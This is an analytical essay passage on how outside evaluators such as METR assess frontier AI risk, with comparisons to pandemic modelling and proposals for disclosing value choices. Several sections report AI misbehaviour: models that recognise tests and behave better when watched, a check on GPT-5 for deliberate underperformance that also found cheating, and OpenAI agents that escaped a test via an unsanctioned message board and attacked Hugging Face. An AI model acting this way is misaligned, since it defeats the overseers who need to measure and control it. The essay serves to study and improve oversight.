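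METR has openly described how this dependence affects its work. In early 2026 it studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the need for good working relationships also gave METR "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These omissions could be ordinary caution only if flattering claims had to meet the same standard.

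Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

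METR's record is evidence against part of this criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Social ties evidently did not stop METR from criticising Anthropic in public, but they could still affect which criticisms it makes, and readers cannot check that.

### The assessment that Anthropic redacted

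METR's most detailed study of a single company shows that an outside evaluator can learn a great deal, little of which the public may see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. To find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, METR interviewed employees about 15 times and examined internal data on test scores, computing and the use of AI.

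METR published its answer on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers could see some of the evidence, mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). But METR had based its conclusions largely on other evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to tell readers this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

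Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the full report. White (2026) declined on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She called the material highly commercially sensitive, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and was still assessing the trade-off.

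Byrne (2026) accepted in his reply that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but said a parliamentary committee could still read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December and added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's argument has no close parallel in the pandemic. Publishing a virus's growth rate does not make the virus spread faster, but a rival developer might work faster after reading how Anthropic had sped up its own work. If so, full publication would worsen the danger that METR was assessing. This is a good argument against telling everyone, but it is much weaker against telling Byrne's committee, which does not build AI models, although the committee might leak.

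Anthropic, which decided what to redact, also had a financial interest in how the report looked. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press) reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. It is unclear whether reporting faster progress would have helped the company, since it might attract investors but also alarm regulators.

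The dispute also concerned a threshold in Anthropic's policy, which treats AI that doubles the pace of research as an early warning. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

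Describing 1.97 as "less than two" reassures readers, while describing it as "about two" warns them. Both descriptions are accurate, so choosing between them means deciding which mistaken impression would do more harm. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version would not have known how close the decision was.

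### How soon mistakes come to light

Pandemic models could fail quickly and in public. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* (Thorén and Gerlee, 2024) describes a Swedish model from early April 2020 that projected 90,000 deaths by 1 June if the existing restrictions continued. The restrictions continued without major changes, and about 6,000 people died. Thorén and Gerlee suggest that the modellers tried to include too much. The model relied on assumptions about household sizes, travel, workplaces, hospital logistics and people's reactions to reported deaths, and no single team could be confident about all of these. Other explanations are possible, but it was clear within two months that the projection was far too high.

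Outcomes barely test forecasts of rare catastrophes. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. The first estimate implies a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies a 99% chance, so ten quiet years would favour the second by a factor of only 1.1. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the first, but it would come too late to help. Two people whose cut-offs lie on either side of the true probability could disagree for decades, whereas in pandemics new data on infections and deaths often settled such disputes in weeks.

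Smaller failures provide more feedback. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, after communicating through an unsanctioned message board, they showed that AI agents could escape a test and attack a real company. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the government what reporting rules covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Reporting rules also matter for evaluation. Epidemiologists could estimate how common infections were by testing random samples of the population, but a few publicised incidents do not show how often AI agents misbehave.

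Productivity is also measurable, though different measures give different results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. A staff survey suggested that the model Claude Mythos had made employees four times as productive. Redwood Research doubts this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. METR had already found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. The twofold figure from METR's own assessment is for how fast the models are improving, not for productivity.

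This kind of evidence can still test a forecast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If Greenblatt and METR meant the same kind of speed-up, Greenblatt's forecast was too low, and this became clear in less than a year.

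### One team or several

Britain's modelling group, SPI-M-O, combined results from several teams, and the CDC in the United States presented forecasts from many research groups. Thorén and Gerlee point out that these groups had all trained their models on the same data, so the forecasts differed only because of their modelling assumptions. No single group's confidence interval could have shown the effect of these assumptions, because a confidence interval is calculated as if the model were correct. A very simple model can have a narrow interval just because it has few parameters to estimate.

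AI companies have begun to involve more outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The company says evaluators should not hold shares in it or depend on it financially or operationally. The British government also tests the most capable models before release, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026).

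That makes at least four outside organisations, but they aren't equivalent to four epidemic models of the same outbreak. SecureBio specialises in biology and METR in what AI systems can do on their own, so each may be the only outside group to examine a particular danger closely. A threshold decision could still rest on the developer's tests and one outside evaluation. Outside reports on individual models are also scarce. METR's list includes only two from 2026, on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

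One team can partly make up for this by analysing its data in several ways. When METR did so at Anthropic, its estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer brought the estimate down from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A second team with the same access to another developer could help decide between these explanations.

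Adding teams does not help when they all make the same assumption, as happened when the British scenarios left out the possibility that Omicron would be mild. If several AI evaluators tested a model with the same weak prompts, they would agree with each other and could all miss the same danger.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model might behave differently because someone is testing it, whereas counting infections does not change how a virus behaves. Developers have reported in system cards that models remarked during a task that it looked like a test. Evaluators therefore have to consider that a model may have changed its behaviour, although such a remark does not prove that it did.

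More testing would not remove the error and would only make evaluators more certain of the wrong figure. A model might break its instructions in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 1%. If its successor behaves just as badly in ordinary use but recognises 96% of tests, they will measure 0.2%, and the new model will look five times as safe.

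METR tried to rule out a related problem, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how it used AI to review the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote while working. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, but this meant the outside evaluator was relying partly on the developer's word. METR added that the approach would need considerable work as models became more capable.

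Viruses adapt, even though they can't recognise a test. Variants that escape people's immunity outcompete those that don't, and Thorén and Gerlee note that modellers usually leave new variants out of short-term forecasts because they are hard to predict. Training could select AI models in a similar way. If a developer retrains a model every time a test reveals bad behaviour, the retraining may remove the behaviour, or it may produce a model that behaves badly only in situations the tests don't cover. METR now recommends checking whether training has suppressed evidence of worse problems.

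Deciding how far to discount a reassuring score is partly a value judgment. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance that the model recognised the test could reasonably ignore that chance if the model will summarise emails, but refuse to rely on the score if the model will control a power station.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

In March 2020, the Imperial College projections described what would happen without stricter measures. The UK government then locked down, and the worst outcomes did not occur. An AI test can also prompt precautions that prevent harm. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest level of hacking ability, so it paused some work on the model. If nobody is harmed, critics may call the warning a false alarm.

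Both warnings were conditional, so the absence of harm does not refute them. The first was that hospitals would overflow if nothing changed, and the second was that a model could help an attacker if it was released without safeguards. A lockdown prevented the first situation, and the release without safeguards never happened. But the absence of harm does not confirm the warnings either, and a careless forecaster can point to an unmet condition as easily as a careful one. The Swedish projection is unusual because it assumed that restrictions would stay as they were, and they more or less did, so the modellers could not use a change of policy to explain why fewer people died than projected.

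Pandemic modellers could still check their assumptions after a lockdown began, because people kept falling ill. If infections fell more slowly than a model predicted, its assumptions about contact between people were probably wrong. An AI developer that adds safeguards against biological weapons may have nothing to observe, because most AI models would never have been used in an attack even without the safeguards.

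AI evaluators have one advantage over pandemic modellers: a developer can keep a model and test it again years later, without its safeguards and with better methods, whereas nobody can rerun March 2020 without a lockdown. In November 2026, a British MP asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model. The public may never learn what would have happened if Anthropic had released it on schedule, but evaluators could still find out what it was able to do. Further tests could therefore refute a claim about a model's abilities, but not a claim about how many people would have misused them.

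## Ways to make the value choices visible

A later test can refute a claim about an AI model only if the original evaluators recorded what they were claiming and what would have changed their minds. Climate scientists, health economists and critics of pandemic modelling have developed several ways to record both, along with the value judgments behind them.

### A register of choices

A register is a table with a row for each choice that evaluators could reasonably have made differently. They should fill it in as they work, because a model can take so long to build that its makers forget some of their own assumptions, as Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues point out in *Sensitivity auditing* (2023).

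The imaginary developer whose model scored 64% on 100 laboratory questions might publish these rows (the details are invented):

| Choice | Alternative | Reason | Who decided | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are amateurs | Trained biologists | There are far more amateurs | Head of safety | Unknown |
| Average of five attempts | Count any success | Shows typical performance | Test engineer | Score rises to 81% |
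| Cut-off at novices' 60% | Experts' 75% | A miss is worse than a false alarm | Chief executive | No further testing |

The "unknown" in the top row is useful because it shows readers who worry about trained biologists that they can't use the score to judge that risk.

In *‘Managing values’ in health economics modelling*, Harvard and Winsberg work through real entries from a Canadian asthma model. The modellers chose to study air filters rather than, for example, programmes to reduce unnecessary antibiotic use. They also have to choose between estimates of how well the filters work, and decide how severe to assume future wildfires will be, which current climate models cannot predict well.

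The column for reasons is the least reliable. Harvard and Winsberg think modellers generally cannot, in practice, state the exact values behind a modelling choice, because they make many choices that depend on each other and cannot foresee all the consequences. For example, the asthma modellers may include both milder and more severe wildfires than in the past to show honest uncertainty, or to make the filters look like poor value in many scenarios, and the register would look the same in both cases. But outsiders can check the column for effects if they have the data.

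Registers also take time. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, warn that forms filled in by hand have not been widely adopted by developers and duplicate work already done for system cards. Their alternative is software that gathers existing documentation automatically. But software can't gather unpublished reasons, and the project leaves decisions such as commitments made before a test to other systems. Someone still has to write the reasons down, so a register is more practical if it covers only the choices that could change the conclusion.

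### Varying the choices and finding the tipping point

A sensitivity analysis identifies the value choices. Many analysts change one input at a time, but *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, a 2020 manifesto by Saltelli, Bammer and 20 colleagues, recommends changing all the inputs together.

The difference can be large when inputs multiply each other. In the earlier example of 20 groups attempting biological attacks each year, an uplift of 1.4 added 80 expected deaths if a successful attack killed 100,000 people. The table varies the number of groups, the uplift and the number of deaths per successful attack.

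| Input that changes | Range | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting an attack | 10 to 40 | 40 to 160 |
| Uplift | 1.2 to 2 | 40 to 200 |
| Deaths in a successful attack | 50,000 to 200,000 | 40 to 160 |
| All three together | As above | 10 to 800 |

If a company set a limit of 300 deaths, its estimate would stay under the limit when it changed any one input alone, but would exceed it for some combinations of changes. Three researchers who co-wrote the manifesto varied everything together in forecasts of how much land farmers will irrigate, and the estimates differed more than fivefold. METR did a comparable exercise in AI when it reanalysed Claude Opus 4.6 and cut a 12-hour time horizon to as little as 5 hours.

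Choosing the ranges is often slow and expensive, according to Lo Piano and colleagues, and it brings value judgments back in. Saltelli and colleagues criticise a World Health Organization projection of up to 190,000 COVID-19 deaths in Africa, which came from raising ten uncertain probabilities by 10% each, with no evidence for choosing 10%. A developer can choose narrow ranges to make a safety claim look firm, and an opponent of regulation can choose ranges so wide that a regulator's estimate looks worthless.

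Threshold analysis avoids having to choose one value judgment in advance. Evaluators report how much worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm for the decision to change. With the cut-off F/(F + M), where p is the probability of danger, the decision changes when

M/F = (1 − p)/p.

If p is 2%, the tipping point is 49. The evaluators can then write that releasing the model is the better choice unless a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. If they can only say that p is between 0.5% and 5%, the tipping point is between 19 and 199.

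Few people can judge intuitively whether one outcome is 49 times as bad as another, so a concrete example helps. Suppose a miss would lead to 10,000 deaths. At p = 2%, releasing the model makes sense only to someone who thinks an unnecessary delay would do at least as much harm as about 200 deaths. A person who expects the model to speed up medical research might believe that, but most people would probably doubt it for a model that writes advertisements.

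Harvard and colleagues suggested the same kind of analysis for the AstraZeneca vaccine's clotting risk. The analysis takes a few minutes once someone has estimated the probability, which is the hard part. It covers only the balance between two errors, not the choice of scenario.

### Auditing the whole calculation

Evaluators can vary every number in a calculation and still answer the wrong question. Sensitivity auditing is a seven-rule checklist meant to catch this in models that inform policy. The European Commission recommends it, and the manifesto's five principles grew partly out of it. Lo Piano and colleagues apply it to PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds' skills, which ranks countries much as a leaderboard ranks AI models.

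| Rule | What the auditors found in PISA |
|---|---|
| Check for mathematics used as rhetoric | A European Commission document converted higher scores into a figure for economic growth |
| Hunt for assumptions | One international standard is supposed to suit every country's schools |
| Detect "garbage in, garbage out" | The published error ignores the effect of leaving out some pupils, over 5% in some countries |
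| Find sensitive assumptions before critics do | Organisers did not respond to calls to test the rankings under other choices |
| Aim for transparency | Outsiders lack the data to test the effect of modelling choices |
| Do the right sums | The test treats education only as a means to economic growth |
| Analyse uncertainty and sensitivity thoroughly | Nobody reports that a country might rank anywhere from, say, fifth to twentieth |

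The PISA auditors raised good questions but did not recalculate the rankings, so they cannot say how far any country would move. Their findings also depend on their own values. Someone who thinks schools should mainly prepare people for work would not object to the test's economic purpose.

The rule about doing the right sums is probably the most useful one for AI, because it includes looking for people who lose from how a question is framed. An auditor of a biological risk rating might ask whether anyone counted the researchers whose legitimate questions the safeguards will block. Outsiders can easily ask such questions, but answering them usually takes data that only the developer has.

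### Saying how much confidence a result deserves

Imperial College's paper of March 2020 projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to stop the virus. Saltelli and colleagues object that this figure looks accurate to two digits, although the modellers' own results ranged from 410,000 to 550,000 when they varied just one input. The philosopher Nguyen (2024), in *Confidence in Covid-19 models*, adds that even the wider range describes only deaths in the model. The model left out care homes and essential workers, and the paper did not discuss how such gaps might make the real number differ from the projection. Nguyen sums up his advice to scientists as "tell me what you think (and why), not (just) what your models say".

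Nguyen recommends borrowing a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Scientists take the range their models produce, consider how the models differ from the world, and adjust the range or its probability. For a high-emissions scenario, climate models gave a 90% probability of 2.6 to 4.8 °C of warming by the end of the century. Because the models share biases and simplifications, the panel's fifth report called that range only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%.

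The authors then state their confidence on a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how well different sources agree. They also write a "traceable account" of how they reached the judgment. Their guidance recommends giving a probability only when confidence is high, although they have not always followed it.

An AI evaluator could use the same method. Suppose a written test gives a 95% probability that a model helps novices plan a biological attack. The evaluator might say only that real-world help with planning is "likely" (high confidence), because attackers would face problems the test leaves out. For laboratory work, where the evidence is poor, the evaluator would give no probability and explain why.

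Modellers in an emergency may have little time for this. Nguyen replies that it needs no new data or computing power, and that Imperial's team already knew its model well from earlier work on influenza. Another worry is that the labels are subjective, so another team might choose different ones. Nguyen accepts this, but argues that mechanically reporting a result known to be inaccurate is no improvement. That is a good reply when the experts are independent, but readers have more reason to prefer a mechanical rule, or at least to insist on the traceable account, when the experts work for the company selling the model.

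Likelihood labels also need definitions. On 16 March 2020 SPI-M-O, the British government's modelling group, called some outcomes "likely" and others "very unlikely" without saying what probabilities it meant or how it had combined its four modelling papers. Labels also make uncertainty much more visible than values, because they do not cover how bad each error would be.

### Fixing the cut-off early and publishing dissent

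Evaluators can register a cut-off with an outsider before the test to show that they didn't choose it to suit the score. STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, includes sample wording for this. In the sample, a fictional developer tells the British and American government institutes in advance that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model improves novices' results by 30 percentage points or more, and another is that most of an expert panel wants stronger safeguards.

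OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" before its automated tests, so registering them would take little effort. Registration would prevent a company from changing a threshold later, but not from choosing a lenient one at the start. No score could reach Anthropic's fivefold threshold for Claude Opus 4, so registering it would have committed the company to nothing. Evaluators may also learn something during a test that justifies a different threshold, and McCaslin and colleagues allow this if the report discloses the change.

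People can disagree about what results mean even when the cut-off is published, so McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to describe notable disagreements and how they dealt with them. In their sample text, three of eight safety staff object to a "medium" rating, and an outside panel supports the rating by two votes to one. The company keeps it but agrees to test the model again sooner. Readers can then see that the decision was close, which they could not tell from the rating alone.

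In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI, the American government's evaluator, printed the claims of the developer, Z.ai, next to its own findings. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of the older GPT-5.2. Printing both claims lets readers see that both could be right, since one is about coding and the other is about overall capabilities.

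Disagreement inside a company is harder to publish because the company decides which disagreements are notable, and in a small team everyone can guess who objected. Publishing the spread of opinions without names would protect people somewhat. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades for the AI Safety Index confidential, but it could publish the spread of those grades.

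### What reporting standards ask for

To satisfy STREAM fully, a company must name the type of attacker it assumes, explain why each test is relevant, and say which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent. It must also say whether it chose those scores before or after the test, and what evidence would have changed its conclusion. These requirements reveal the scenario and the cut-off. But a company could meet all of them without explaining why it chose one attacker over another, how it weighed misses against false alarms, or who set the cut-off. McCaslin and colleagues also stress that STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a clear description of a badly flawed test can score well.

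In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test in Anthropic's report was 11 of 23, and in Google DeepMind's it was 5 of 19. None of the three reports included a sample test question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions.

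These reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM came out, so the grades don't show whether the standard has changed anything. The grades may also make the industry look better than it is, because Reed and colleagues picked companies that already published an unusual amount. The grading involved some judgment, but two analysts usually scored each test separately and the companies could object before the grades were final.

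One of the paper's examples shows why methods and values are hard to separate in practice. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test with a single correct answer per question, and it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The test's makers later used a harder version, in which the model had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no more capable in virology than o1. OpenAI did state which format it used, but did not explain that this might hide an improvement. Disclosing a choice is much less useful if readers can't tell how it affected the result.

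Reporting is generally worse outside safety tests. Reuel and colleagues examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Some of the missing information may exist in places their software did not search. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so readers usually have no second result to compare.

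Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks (34%) included a statement of the risks they did not cover. Adding a sentence on this would be one of the easiest disclosures to make, and it would show readers an important value judgment.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework, and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* lists risk thresholds among its required contents. Before releasing a model, a developer must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers may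 redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. Large developers send summaries of the risk from their internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

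These laws only partly cover value choices. California requires companies to describe their thresholds, which makes that choice visible. But the main duties in the three states don't appear to require a company to say how bad it considers a false alarm, or why it tests for one kind of attacker and not another. An auditor in Illinois could find that a company had followed its framework perfectly, even if most people would consider the framework's thresholds far too lenient.

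The laws also contain value judgments. California's covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and serious crimes committed by AI systems, such as cyberattacks. Like OpenAI's framework, it leaves out slower harms, such as people becoming too dependent on AI, although a legislature has a better claim than a company to make that choice. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects more broadly that "mere transparency is insufficient" because some companies have already warned that their models could help people create biological threats.

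### Rewriting "Biological risk: Medium"

Suppose a fictitious company's scorecard contains the line "Biological risk: Medium" and nothing else. The company could replace it with this:

> **Biological risk: Medium.** The scenario is a group of amateurs with $15,000 making a known virus, and it leaves out trained biologists. Novices with the model scored 1.6 times as high on a written planning test as novices with a search engine (95% interval 1.2 to 2.1). Before testing, the company set the cut-offs at 1.5 for Medium and 2.5 for High. It set the Medium cut-off low because it considers missing a danger 50 times as bad as restricting a safe model. The chief executive chose both cut-offs and the rating. Two of nine safety staff preferred High.

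The new version has 93 words, and people can now disagree with particular parts of it. Someone who thinks that doubling an amateur's performance is a high risk would set the threshold for High at 2 and notice that the interval extends above it. Someone more worried about needless restrictions would notice that the interval also extends below 1.5, so the true rating could be Low. Someone worried about trained biologists would know to look for other evidence.

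OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company is treating three models as "High" in biological and chemical risk, with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". A separate document, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, defines "High", including the attacker and the baseline. Readers of both documents still have to guess how much remaining risk OpenAI considers sufficiently small.

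A scorecard with six risks and four models has 24 ratings, so the longer version, at 93 words per rating, would take more than 2,200 words. A designer could shorten it by stating the scenario, cut-offs and error preference once for each risk, then giving only the result and any dissent for each model.

### Whether disclosure helps

The best evidence suggests that companies would lose only a little public trust by admitting uncertainty, less than they might fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. People who saw a number with its uncertainty regarded the number as less certain, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than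 figures. This favours giving a range, such as "1.2 to 2.1", over writing "there is some uncertainty".

Admitting to values may be riskier than admitting to uncertainty. *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) showed people statements by a hypothetical scientist about BPA, a chemical used in plastics, and found preliminary evidence that scientists who acknowledge their values can seem less credible. The effect depended on whether the reader shared the scientist's values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against those values. An AI company that says it considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm might therefore lose some trust among people who would have chosen a different number. That loss is not necessarily bad, because those people have good reason to rely less on the company's rating.

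Neither study was about AI, and trust is an imperfect measure of success, because a disclosure that made people trust a careless evaluator less would be working well. A more useful measure would be whether people who read the longer version of a rating make better decisions than people who see only "Medium".

Many readers will ignore the details, as many did with the Q&A beside METR's chart. Disclosing them can still help those readers if specialists study them. Outside researchers could question how Anthropic classified Claude Opus 4 because the company had published the scores, group sizes and cut-offs from its trial. Reuel and colleagues serve both kinds of reader with separate displays for researchers and policymakers.

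A more serious objection is that disclosure can make bias worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. By analogy, a company might feel freer to be lenient once it has announced that it tests its own products and sets its own cut-offs. This is a reason to prefer disclosures that someone can check, such as a cut-off registered before the test, over general admissions of a conflict of interest.

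Some details could also help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving these out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. Most value choices don't need this treatment. Knowing who set a cut-off, for example, doesn't help anyone make a weapon. The choice of scenario is more sensitive, because announcing that nobody has tested how much a model helps trained biologists might show them where the safeguards are weakest. A company could show the scenario row of its register only to the government institute and publish the other rows.
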